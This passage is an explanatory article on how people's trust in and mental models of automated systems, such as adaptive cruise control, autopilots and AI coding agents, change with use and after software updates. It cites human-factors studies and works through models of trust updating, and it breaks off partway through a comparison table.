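# How people's beliefs about automated systems change with use, and how mistaken beliefs lead to unsafe use

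## People who supervise automated systems, and what they believe about them

Automation is technology that does work people used to do, such as collecting information, making decisions or controlling a machine. People still supervise most automated systems. Drivers watch cars that steer themselves, pilots watch autopilots, control room operators watch chemical plants, and programmers watch AI agents, which are programs that use language models to write code and run commands to finish a task. These people all hold beliefs about what the system can do, how often it goes wrong and how much warning it will give. Their beliefs change with use, and they watch the system more or less closely as a result. Often this is sensible learning, but it can also produce false beliefs that lead people to use the system carelessly or break safety rules. Most of the terms for describing this process come from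 human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers call a cycle of sensing and acting a loop. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. A human is "in the loop" when a person performs part of that cycle.

The phrase is loose. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, traced an early use to a 1972 American patent for aircraft control, and reported that the specialists in their working group disagreed about what the loop was. They settled on a definition that combines physical control with monitoring. Someone who steers and watches the road is in the loop. Someone who has handed over the steering and pedals but still watches is on the loop, and someone who has stopped watching is out of it. In everyday speech,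 though, "human in the loop" covers anyone who watches and can step in.

In a partially automated car, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Merat and colleagues describe driving as control on several time scales: steering and braking from moment to moment, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds or minutes, and route choice over minutes or hours. Partial automation does most of the moment-to-moment steering and braking. The driver must still notice hazards the car misses, such as a stopped lorry, and so must stay on the loop for the whole journey with very little to do.

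A pilot with an autopilot has more say in how to divide the work. The pilot chooses when to switch the autopilot on, gives it a height and heading or hands the route to the flight management computer, and then watches the instruments. Bender (2025) lists mental workload, trust, self-confidence, the automation's reliability and possibly age among the influences on that choice.

A programmer's AI agent edits files, installs software and sometimes deletes things. Before some of these actions, it shows a permission prompt and waits for the programmer to approve. The programmer is in the loop only at that point. Many agents also have an auto-approve setting that lets them act without asking each time. A programmer who turns it on is on the loop while reading what the agent does, and out of the loop after walking away.

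### Mental model, trust, reliance and calibration

A mental model is a user's beliefs about what a system does, when it works, when it fails, and what it needs from the user. A driver might believe that the car keeps its lane on motorways, fails to do so where the lane markings have worn away, and sounds a warning before it fails. The belief about the warning may be wrong, perhaps because the only warning the driver has ever heard was for taking their hands off the wheel.

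Trust is a user's expectation that the system will do its job in a situation where the user could be harmed if it does not. Reliance is letting the system act, or accepting its output, without checking. The distinction comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust is the most widely used in research on automated vehicles. The review treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and links them in a sequence taken from social psychology: beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. *Trust in automation* argues that nobody can fully understand a complex system while working with it, so trust guides the decision to rely on it when understanding is incomplete.

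Calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the system's performance in a given situation. Overtrust is more trust than that performance warrants, and undertrust is less.

People's reliance on automation often doesn't match their trust in it. A programmer may think an agent's code is mediocre but accept it because it spans forty files and the deadline is tonight. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes simulations of a pasteurisation plant, a standard laboratory task in this field, in which participants turned to an automatic controller with low reliability when faults left them unable to run the plant by hand. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to set it up. Self-confidence also affects reliance, as people who doubt their own skill tend to favour the automatic controller, while those who are confident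 in themselves and wary of the machine prefer to work by hand.

People's stated trust in an automated system is only loosely connected to how much they use it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a study in which seventeen military aviators completed four sessions of a simulated flight task. Automation was available for each of the task's four parts and was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor their stated trust in this system predicted how much they used it, though higher workload was associated with accepting the system's prompts to switch the automation on. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but a wider review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024),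 also found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A survey in which users say they distrust a system is therefore weak evidence that they check its work.

In research on alarms, "compliance" means acting when the system raises an alert, whereas in law and workplace safety it means obeying a rule. Ranes and colleagues use it in roughly the first sense, for switching on the automation after a prompt. A driver who touches the wheel at every attention reminder (the warning a car gives when its sensors suggest that the driver isn't paying attention) and then goes back to a phone complies in the first sense but not the second. From here on, "responding to alerts" refers to the first sense and "following the rules" to the second.

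### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into four kinds, and researchers still use their labels. "Use" is the neutral term for an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" means relying on automation too much, so that the operator misses a failure or makes a biased decision. "Disuse" means neglecting automation that would help. "Abuse" means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result.

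Lee and See describe misuse as people unknowingly breaking an assumption on which the automation depends, whereas in debates about AI policy the word usually means using a system to do harm. They cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. Deliberately departing from a rule of use is a violation, and people may do it with or without a false belief about the machine. Lee and See's example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

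False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many of them to designers choosing how sensitive to make an alarm without considering how rare the danger is. For example, a fault might be present in one hour out of every 1,000, and an alarm might sound in 99 per cent of the hours with the fault and, wrongly, in 1 per cent of the hours without it. Over 1,000 hours, the alarm would sound about once for a real fault and ten times falsely. It would look excellent in the designer's tests, but the operator would have good reason to ignore it because about ten out of every eleven alarms would be false.

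The example also shows why the list includes abuse. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad habit may have started with someone else's decision.

### What makes trust appropriate

Misuse and disuse describe behaviour, and Lee and See wanted to describe the trust behind it. Calibration alone was too coarse for this, so they added "resolution", which is how finely a person's trust varies with a system's performance. Suppose a lane-keeping system fails once in 10,000 kilometres on motorways and once in 50 kilometres on country roads. A driver who rates it nine out of ten on motorways and eight out of ten on country roads knows it is worse on country roads but badly underestimates how much worse.

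Trust has "specificity" when it attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. A pilot whose trust has functional specificity can trust the autopilot to hold an altitude but doubt one of its other modes. A driver whose trust has temporal specificity trusts the car less when heavy rain begins and more when the rain stops. A user whose trust lacks specificity can judge a system's average reliability correctly but misjudge it in the situations where it fails.

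Lee and See also argue that trust rests on performance, process and purpose. A driver may trust a car because it has kept its lane for a year (performance), because the driver knows that a camera follows the painted lines (process), or because the maker designed the system for motorways (purpose). People infer one from another, as when a driver guesses how the car works from a year of good performance. Trust is fairly stable when it rests on several of these, but can collapse quickly when it rests on just one.

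Trust seems to help explain how people use automation, even though a machine has no loyalty or goodwill to trust in. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions of its own, although it carries those of its designers, and that it does not respond to being trusted as a colleague would. But they cite an experiment in which participants in the pasteurisation task could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, which was in fact the same controller. Trust was more strongly related to the decision to hand over when participants believed they were dealing with a machine.

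### Bainbridge's ironies

Well before the term "abuse" appeared, Bainbridge (1983) described how a designer's choices can leave an operator with an impossible job. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, is mainly about process plants. She argued that designers may see operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. Operators are then left with the tasks that designers cannot work out how to automate, which amount to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

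Taking over is hard because the operator no longer runs the plant from day to day. Manual skill fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice and make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who must act at once doesn't have that time. The plant probably also has something unusual wrong with it, so running it takes more skill than usual.

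Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If an automatic alarm does the watching, somebody must still notice when the alarm breaks. Keeping a written log does not ensure attention either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. When a computer is used because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

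Scattered studies support Bainbridge's argument, but her half-hour limit looks too strict. Lee and See cite a study in which people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all failures, though most operators have other tasks as well. In *Automation and the Human*, the Volpe Center's summary of a roundtable, Robert Sumwalt of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, made the general point that "humans are not good monitors of highly automated systems." The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's observations to office work in which AI agents do the job and a human operator watches.

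### The cycle of belief and use

Operators who step back from a process lose skill, and they also lose the information on which they base their beliefs. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe the steps of this loop for drivers. Before the first trip, a driver already has a mental model of the car, based on the manual, the media and other people's stories, and influenced by temperament. The model sets the driver's expectations and so the starting level of trust. Trust affects how far the driver relies on the car in a given situation. The driver then sees how the car behaves, judges whether relying on it was right, and adjusts the mental model, which becomes the starting point for the next trip.

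People's beliefs about an automated system affect how much they rely on it, their reliance affects what they see of its performance, and what they see changes their beliefs. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller and runs the pump by hand cannot find out whether the controller has improved. Lee and See contrast this with automation that only supplies information, such as a system that marks possible targets on a screen, where the user can compare the marks with the raw picture without relying on them. People may also check a highly trusted system less often, so they miss occasional faults and their trust can keep growing. A programmer who answers an AI agent's permission prompts has a chance to read the proposed commands before they run, while one who has chosen auto-approve may look only at the finished work.

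### An aid that fails once in 200 uses

A hypothetical aid illustrates the cycle. It produces answers, such as pieces of code or routes, and fails on average once in 200 uses (0.5 per cent). Failures occur at random, so a long run of good answers doesn't change the chance that the next one will be wrong. The user can check each answer, which takes time but always exposes a failure, or accept it immediately, in which case a failure goes unnoticed at least until it causes visible harm.

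If an automated aid fails about once in 200 uses, a user with calibrated trust expects about that failure rate. A user who expects one failure in 2,000 uses overtrusts the aid, and a user who expects one in 20 undertrusts it.

Now suppose Ann and Ben each use the aid 2,000 times, and it fails about ten times for each of them. Ann checks every answer and finds all of her failures. Ben checks one answer in ten, picked at random, and finds about one. If Ben divides that one failure by his 2,000 uses, he will conclude that the aid fails a tenth as often as it does. He would get the rate right if he divided by the 200 answers he checked, but to do that he has to remember that he doesn't know whether the other 1,800 were correct.

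Treating failures as random is a simplification. Suppose instead that one use in ten is difficult and that all the failures occur in those uses. The overall failure rate is still one in 200, but difficult uses fail one time in 20. Someone whose trust matches the average rate then slightly undertrusts the aid on easy uses and expects only a tenth of the failures that will occur on difficult ones.

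## The user's mental model, and how use and software updates make it wrong

Ann and Ben ended up with different beliefs about the aid's failure rate. A mental model includes much more than that, such as beliefs about which modes the system has and which one is active.

Much of the research on how mental models change concerns adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Drivers who understand ACC know that the car will speed up again when a slower vehicle moves out of the way, and that pressing the brake puts the system on standby. They also know that the sensors may miss a stopped car or a motorcycle riding off-centre in its lane, and that they must still steer.

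Drivers can learn some of this on the road, but their own duties are harder to learn that way. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) quotes guidance from the US road safety regulator that, to an average driver, a very good partially automated system may appear to behave the same way as a more advanced one that doesn't need constant watching. In both cars the wheel turns by itself and the car keeps its lane. The driver has to find out which system the car has from the manual, the dealer or an attention reminder.

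### How researchers measure a mental model

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they ask questions and watch behaviour. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, gave car owners twenty true-or-false statements about adaptive cruise control (ACC). One false statement was that ACC reacts to stationary objects in the road, such as a traffic cone. The owners rated their confidence in each answer and predicted what the car would do in three traffic scenes. Eight of these 23 questions concerned what ACC does, and fifteen concerned its limits.

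Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), used 54 statements and combined accuracy and confidence in a single score. They converted a driver's agreement with each statement to a number from −5 (completely wrong) to 5 (completely right). They then multiplied right answers by 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high confidence, and wrong answers by 1, 2 or 6. A completely right answer given with high confidence earned 15 points, and a completely wrong one given with high confidence lost 30.

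The heavy penalty makes sense, since a driver who is sure that the car will brake has no reason to get ready to brake. But the score also rises when drivers merely become surer of something true they already believed, which makes it look as if they have learned something. A driver who fully agrees with a true statement gets 5 points at low confidence and 15 at high confidence.

Questionnaires also measure what people can work out at a desk, which may differ from what they expect when driving on a motorway. Some researchers therefore put drivers in a simulator, stage a situation the system can't handle, and time their response. Others give drivers a visual task to do on the side, assuming that people who expect trouble will do less of it.

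### The designer's model, the operator's model and the actual system

To mark an answer right or wrong, a researcher needs to know how the system actually behaves. The manual may not show this, because it describes the system as its designers understood it. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012), a book on how accidents happen in complex systems, distinguishes the designer's model, the operator's model and the actual system, and explains why all three tend to differ.

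Designers form their model before the system exists, so they work with ideals and averages. In Leveson's example, the designer's model uses an average closing time for a valve, but real valves vary because materials and manufacture differ. If the design assumes four seconds and the valve in one plant takes six, the training and written procedures will still use the designer's figure, so a new operator will start out believing that the valve closes in four seconds. After some months of running the plant, the operator may know that it takes six.

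The plant keeps changing as parts wear and engineers alter it. The company revises its procedures and training from time to time, but they always lag behind these changes. Operators may also work under time pressure that the procedures don't account for. In Leveson's account, operators keep their model up to date by testing it against the plant, and they can discover the current limits of safe operation only by occasionally crossing them. Designers who take operators out of the control loop remove the opportunity to test their model, and may then be surprised when an operator acts on an outdated belief.

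When a user departs from the manual, the user may have misunderstood the system, or the manual may be out of date. Leveson observes that when operators have a better model of the system than the designer, people regard them as doing their job, but when their model is worse, people often blame them, even if it was reasonable given what they knew.

Designers can hold false beliefs for a long time too. Mukherjee and colleagues cite the argument that users' workarounds hide design flaws from manufacturers. If drivers learn to brake early at a junction where the car tends to misjudge the traffic, nothing goes wrong, and the manufacturer may never hear about the flaw. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's scheme to AI systems and adds another group, people who are affected by a system but neither design nor operate it. Dobbe recommends that everyone involved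 compare and update their mental models periodically.

Leveson proposes mechanisms by which users' beliefs change, but doesn't say how quickly those beliefs become more accurate or which ones stay wrong. Driving researchers have tried to measure both.

### What drivers learn from a description and from the road

Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave people different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control (ACC) system and studied how their beliefs about it changed with experience. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the experiment. Fifty-one people, in three matched groups of seventeen, drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times over six weeks. One group had read a correct description, another had read one that left out the problems they would meet, and the third had read one that included extra problems that never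 occurred.

With experience, the mental models of the two misinformed groups converged on that of the correctly informed group. However, drivers who had read a description that made the system sound better than it was lost trust in it throughout the study. Trust rose steadily in the correctly informed group, even though those drivers met the same failures. It also rose among drivers who had read about non-existent problems, though from a lower starting point.

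The drivers also worked on a visual task throughout, and how often they completed it roughly indicated how much trouble they expected. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task in situations that the ACC might not handle. Drivers given the flattering description did less only after the system had failed once in that kind of situation. This is perhaps the experiment's most practical result, because the first failure on a real road could cause a crash.

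Drivers who expected the non-existent problems began to forget them, and by the second drive they were less watchful in those situations. In the simulator this made their beliefs more accurate, since the problems weren't real. But the drivers couldn't have known that, because they had no way to tell a fault the car doesn't have from one that hasn't come up yet.

A study on real roads found the same forgetting, but of limits that the system did have. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had fifteen drivers who were new to ACC read the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. They levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 kilometres and three and a half hours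 at the wheel, and did not fall afterwards. Meanwhile, limits that the drivers had read about but never met on the road tended to drop out of their mental models.

The drivers' trust therefore stayed stable while they were losing part of their knowledge. The figure of 185 kilometres also needs some care, because the drivers covered one route of about 37 kilometres five times and met much the same bends and junctions each time. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by the different situations a driver has met rather than by hours or kilometres. By that measure, these drivers were still fairly inexperienced when their trust levelled off. On a more varied route, their trust might have levelled off later, or more than once, but this can't be determined from a study with fifteen drivers and no comparison group.

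Walker and colleagues add that experience can improve a driver's guesses about new situations. For example, someone who has seen ACC lose track of a motorcycle on a bend might well expect it to lose a bicycle. How much people generalise in this way matters a great deal because nobody can encounter every limit of the system.

### New owners' first six months

Carney and colleagues followed drivers in their own cars for six months in a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. They recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with ACC within the previous six weeks, and 37 completed the study. The owners took the 23-question test six times and reported every week how far they had driven with ACC and whether the car had done anything they didn't understand.

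The owners knew most of what ACC does from the start, scoring 89.5 per cent on those questions in the first test and 87.8 per cent in the last. They knew less about its limits, scoring 57.5 per cent at first and 65.9 per cent after six months. Someone who guessed on all the true-or-false questions about limits and got nothing right on the three traffic scenes would average 40 per cent. The overall score rose from 68.6 to 74.9 per cent, but a change of that size in so small a group could be chance (p = 0.08).

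Owners' confidence in their answers rose from 70.6 to 84.1 per cent, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance, while the answers themselves improved only a little. The final figures don't prove that the average owner was overconfident, because confidence and accuracy were scored on different scales. An owner with no confidence in any answer would still have scored 25 per cent for confidence.

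The owners differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Carney and colleagues used a statistical method to sort them into four groups by their score and confidence on the final test.

| Group at six months | Owners | Final score (%) | Change in score (points) | Final confidence (%) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, high confidence | 10 | 90.5 | +15.2 | 93.6 | +19.2 |
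| High score, lower confidence | 8 | 87.5 | +25.0 | 75.0 | +2.8 |
| Low score, high confidence | 12 | 67.0 | −3.6 | 89.8 | +18.5 |
| Low score, lower confidence | 7 | 51.6 | −11.2 | 71.1 | +8.9 |

The largest group consists of twelve people who answered a third of the questions wrongly but were almost as confident as the best-informed owners. Carney and colleagues consider this group the most worrying. However, the results don't show that six months of driving made nineteen people's understanding worse. Because the groups depend on the final test, anyone who happened to do badly that day would land in a low-scoring group and appear to have declined. Grouping people this way also exaggerates the rise in confidence among the confident groups. In addition, ACC differs between cars, so an owner may have lost marks for a belief that was true of their own car.

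Twenty-seven of the owners finished with a simulator drive that included situations ACC could not handle. In one, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a slow motorcycle, but the simulated ACC did not respond to the motorcycle and accelerated to 70 miles an hour. Among these owners, scores on the knowledge test did not predict how soon they braked or steered.

Carney and colleagues then added data on drivers from an earlier experiment, reported in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies*. Its researchers had used screening and training to form a well-informed group, who got 93 per cent of the test right, and a poorly informed group, who got 66 per cent. In the combined data, people with higher scores responded sooner in all three situations analysed. Part of that pattern may come from other differences between the groups,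 such as how much practice or instruction they had received. After six months with their own cars, the owners knew more than the poorly informed group but less than the well-informed one.

### Ordinary drives and rare events

If drivers forget the limits they never encounter, encountering more of them should help. Pradhan and colleagues tested this at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with sixteen drivers who had little or no experience of adaptive cruise control (ACC). Each made four simulator drives about a week apart, with five staged events in each. For all the drivers, three of the events were fairly common situations that ACC can't handle, such as a group of cyclists in the lane or thick fog. For half the drivers, the other two events were harmless, such as a row of billboards. For the other half, they were rarer problems, such as a vehicle ahead that straddled two lanes.

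Scores rose in both groups over the four sessions. Drivers who encountered the rare problems averaged 8.1 out of 15 points per statement, compared with 5.8 for the other drivers. The other drivers took until the fourth session to reach the level the rare-problem group had reached after its first.

Varied experience may explain this result, but the study's design leaves other explanations open. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that the number of problems may have mattered more than their rarity, because drivers in the rare-problem group met twenty difficult situations in all and the others only twelve. Each group had only eight people, who first took the test after the first drive, so some of the gap between groups may have existed before anyone drove. Because the score includes confidence, part of the improvement over the weeks may be growing certainty rather than new knowledge.

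The better-informed group also trusted the system less (an average of 3.6 against 4.7 on a standard questionnaire) and found the drives more mentally demanding. Their lower trust may well be better calibrated, since they had seen more of what ACC can't do. They still took over less often in the common situations, switching ACC off in 15.6 per cent of them, compared with 25.8 per cent for the other group. Perhaps a group of cyclists seems less alarming to someone who has just met an oncoming car in their own lane, but the data can't confirm that.

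### Knowing the rules but not the mode

A driver could answer every question in these studies correctly and still hold a dangerous false belief. Suppose a driver using ACC brakes briefly for a merging lorry, which puts the system on standby. The driver knows that braking does this, but is thinking about the lorry and doesn't notice that it has happened. A minute later the car approaches slow traffic, and the driver waits for it to brake, believing ACC is still active.

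Human factors researchers use the term mode confusion for cases where the user understands how each mode works but is wrong about which one is active. Sarter and Woods made the idea well known in the 1990s through their work on airline pilots, whose flight computers have many modes and can switch between them without a direct command from the pilot. Mode confusion has contributed to several crashes. Drivers face a simpler version in some cars, where the automatic steering turns off when the lane markings fade but the cruise control stays on, so the car still feels automated even though it has stopped steering.

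Mode confusion is hard to measure or correct. The driver's false belief is about which mode is active now and may last only seconds, so a questionnaire before or after the drive will miss it. Knowing more about the system's rules helps only if the driver also notices the mode change. The problem therefore seems to be one for designers to solve, with displays and sounds that make the active mode obvious.

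Recent research suggests that better displays alone won't stop drivers from confusing modes. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) observed people using different driver assistance systems, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them in depth. Whatever the interface looked like, drivers confused modes, failed to act when they should have and took wrong actions. The researchers traced much of this to what the drivers already believed about the systems. A driver who thinks that a car has a single "self-driving" function, for instance, has no reason to look for a symbol showing which of two functions is on, and so may keep confusing the two.

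Some researchers now also use "mode confusion" for the lasting error. *Do I have it?* (2026) defines the term as a mismatch between what drivers think their car's automation can do and what it does. The paper reports a survey of 1,487 American owners of vehicles whose makers list ACC and lane-keeping assistance as standard equipment, which tested whether the owners knew they had these features. Not knowing that a car has ACC is a different problem from thinking that ACC is active when it is on standby, and it needs a different solution. Here, "mode confusion" refers only to mistakes about which mode is active.

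### When an update moves the errors

In the cases so far, the system stayed the same while the user's beliefs about it changed. A software update changes the system, so a user who has made no mistakes can still end up with a false belief about it.

The hypothetical aid described earlier fails once in 200 uses, and only in the one use in ten that is difficult. A user who has learned this pattern checks the difficult uses and accepts the rest. Over 2,000 uses, the aid fails about ten times and the user catches every failure. The maker then releases a version that fails half as often, but only on easy uses. Although the new version is twice as reliable, it leaves the user worse off, because the user still checks only the difficult uses and misses all of the roughly five failures in the next 2,000 uses.

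Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) developed and tested this idea in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They borrowed a term from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. They count an AI update as compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. Such an update adds no new mistakes in cases the user has good reason not to check.

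In the experiment, online workers played a game in which they sorted objects on an imaginary assembly line as defective or sound. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker either accepted it or used a slower method that was always right. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and the slower method earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would break even on average. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for instance on blue squares.

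Each game had 150 rounds. After 75, Bansal and colleagues replaced Marvin, which was right 80 per cent of the time, with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. Some workers got a compatible update, in which Marvin might, for example, go from getting all blue squares wrong to getting only small blue squares wrong. Their results improved. Others got an equally accurate update that made new kinds of errors. They did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

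The game is deliberately artificial. The workers couldn't become experts in the task itself, so their results depended on how well they understood Marvin. They also saw the result of every decision immediately, whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong prediction about a patient may not find out for weeks, and a programmer may not find a bug until long after accepting the code. Relearning would probably take much longer in those cases than it did in the game.

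Bansal and colleagues also asked how often ordinary retraining moves the errors. They measured this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version gets 80 cases out of 100 right and the new one gets 85, including only 68 of the original 80. Then C is 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. The new version makes 15 mistakes instead of 20, but 12 of them are in cases where users had learned they could rely on the system.

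They trained classifiers to predict whether an offender would commit another crime, whether a hospital patient would die and whether a borrower would default. For each task, they trained classifiers on 200 examples and then new ones on 5,000. The new classifiers were always better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, a new classifier for hospital deaths was wrong in 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right. Many real updates add less data than this, so the scores may exaggerate how much a typical update changes.

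Standard training doesn't prevent this, since it rewards a new version only for accuracy, regardless of which cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for mistakes in cases that the old version had handled correctly. A moderate penalty made the classifiers more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Requiring high compatibility reduced accuracy more, so a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up to keep mistakes where users expect them.

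### Updated cars and updated AI models

Car makers now send software updates over mobile networks (over-the-air, or OTA, updates), and some change how the car drives. Motor1's *Automakers Are Quietly Halting Weekly OTA Updates* reports that makers are moving to fewer, larger updates, which increasingly adjust the driver assistance systems, and that they release them to small groups of cars first. Two neighbours with the same model may therefore have different software for a while, so advice that is correct for one car could be wrong for the other.

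A software update can make even a driver's basic beliefs about a car wrong, such as the belief that the brakes will work. According to Barry, of Consumer Reports, the driver of a Volvo XC90 crashed in May 2025 after an update affected the brakes, and that October some Jeeps lost power on the road after a failed update. Both makers corrected the fault with another update. These were defects rather than cases of misplaced trust, and no driver could reasonably have expected them.

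An intended change is more relevant to mental models, because the driver is supposed to adapt to it. In *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) studied how well people understand a new system and how confident they are about it. People who had tried a collision warning and intervention system were more confident about it but understood it no better. People who had tried a system that helped to control the car understood it better but weren't necessarily more confident. One possible reason is that the effects of a system that controls the car are visible all the time, whereas a collision system does nothing visible on most journeys.

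Kim also found that knowing an earlier system helped users where the new one worked the same way and hindered them where it didn't. This fits Bansal and colleagues' results, though the setting is quite different. Experienced users start with an advantage over beginners, but then apply the old rules where they no longer hold.

A programmer who uses an AI agent faces the same problem when its maker replaces the language model behind it. The programmer may have learned that the old model wrote reliable database code but weak tests, and so may have checked the tests more closely than the database code. The new model could be better at both and still fail at something the programmer no longer checks.

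People often go on trusting a system after an update has made it worse, according to work by Zhang and colleagues cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study of AI systems that change in response to users' feedback. The study also cites evidence that people tend to assume an update is an improvement. It often is, and someone who distrusted every new version would waste a lot of time checking. But an update that improves average performance can still make the system worse at the particular kinds of work the user has stopped checking.

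*Assessing Policy Updates* cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that just telling users that a model has been updated can help repair their trust after a failure. But a programmer who knows only that the model has changed doesn't know where it now makes errors, so they must either check everything again for a while or wait for something to break.

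## How successes and failures change trust

A user's trust falls when an automated system fails, and usually recovers as the system goes on working. Psychologists have measured both changes since the early 1990s, at first by asking people to run a simulated plant and rate their trust in its controllers. Later researchers wrote rules that predict how much trust should change after each success or failure, and compared the predictions with people's ratings.

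### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray published the best-known of these experiments in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, and could switch any of them off and do its job by hand. The experimenters then introduced faults. A pump's flow rate might differ from the rate the operator had set by an average of 15 to 35 per cent.

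*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) found that both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. After a brief fault, trust dipped and then recovered gradually. During a continuous fault, trust kept falling until operators understood what was wrong and learned to work around it.

Lee and Moray summarised the pattern in an equation, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce. With the numbers multiplied out, it is:

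T(t) = 0.57 T(t−1) − 0.74 F(t) + 0.30 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, t is the current trial, and t−1 is the previous trial. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (a 15 per cent gap) to 4 (a 35 per cent gap). P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible.

If the largest fault occurs on only one trial and performance stays the same, trust on that trial is about 3 points lower than it would have been. It is still 0.5 points lower on the next trial and 0.3 on the one after. If the fault continues, the loss grows from 3 points to 3.5 on the second trial and levels off at about 4.1. Trust falls further if the fault also spoils the plant's output, because lower performance reduces trust too.

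The equation includes terms from no further back than the previous trial, since adding earlier ones didn't improve the fit. Earlier trials still count through T(t−1), which already contains their effects, but their influence shrinks by 43 per cent with each new trial.

Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control. The same fault can therefore change one person's behaviour and not another's. If a fault lowers two operators' trust from 8 to 5, the one whose self-confidence is 4 will probably leave the controller on, while the one whose self-confidence is 6 will probably switch it off.

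Lee reports that a model with trust, self-confidence and a term for each operator's personal bias accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. Patton and Wickens found a low correlation between trust and use, but they compared different people, whereas this model described the same people over time and allowed for some of them favouring manual control from the start. Someone's trust rating may be a good predictor of when they will change how much they use a system, even if it is a poor predictor of how their use compares with a colleague's.

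The operators were novices, and the plant ran slowly compared with a cockpit or a car. The exact coefficients probably don't apply anywhere else.

### Two rules for learning from outcomes

Two simpler rules apply to any system whose results the user can classify as successes or failures. In both, trust is the user's estimate of how likely the system is to succeed next time. That estimate is a large part of trust, but not all of it.

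The error-correction rule, which psychologists call the delta rule, is:

new T = old T + a × (x − old T)

T is trust, from 0 to 1. The outcome x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The learning rate a, also between 0 and 1, determines how much each outcome changes trust. The part in brackets is the user's prediction error, so an outcome the user fully expected leaves trust unchanged.

The Bayesian rule counts:

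T = (p + s) ÷ (p + q + s + f)

Here s and f are the numbers of successes and failures the user has seen. The numbers p and q describe what the user believed beforehand, as if the user had already seen p successes and q failures. These values vary between people, even for the same system. Formally, the user's belief is a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is, and T is its mean. The curve narrows as the user sees more outcomes.

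Suppose a user starts with trust of 0.5 and sees 50 successes, then one failure, then ten more successes. The first rule uses a learning rate of 0.1, and the second uses p = 2 and q = 2.

| Point in the sequence | Error-correction rule | Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After 50 successes | 0.997 | 0.963 |
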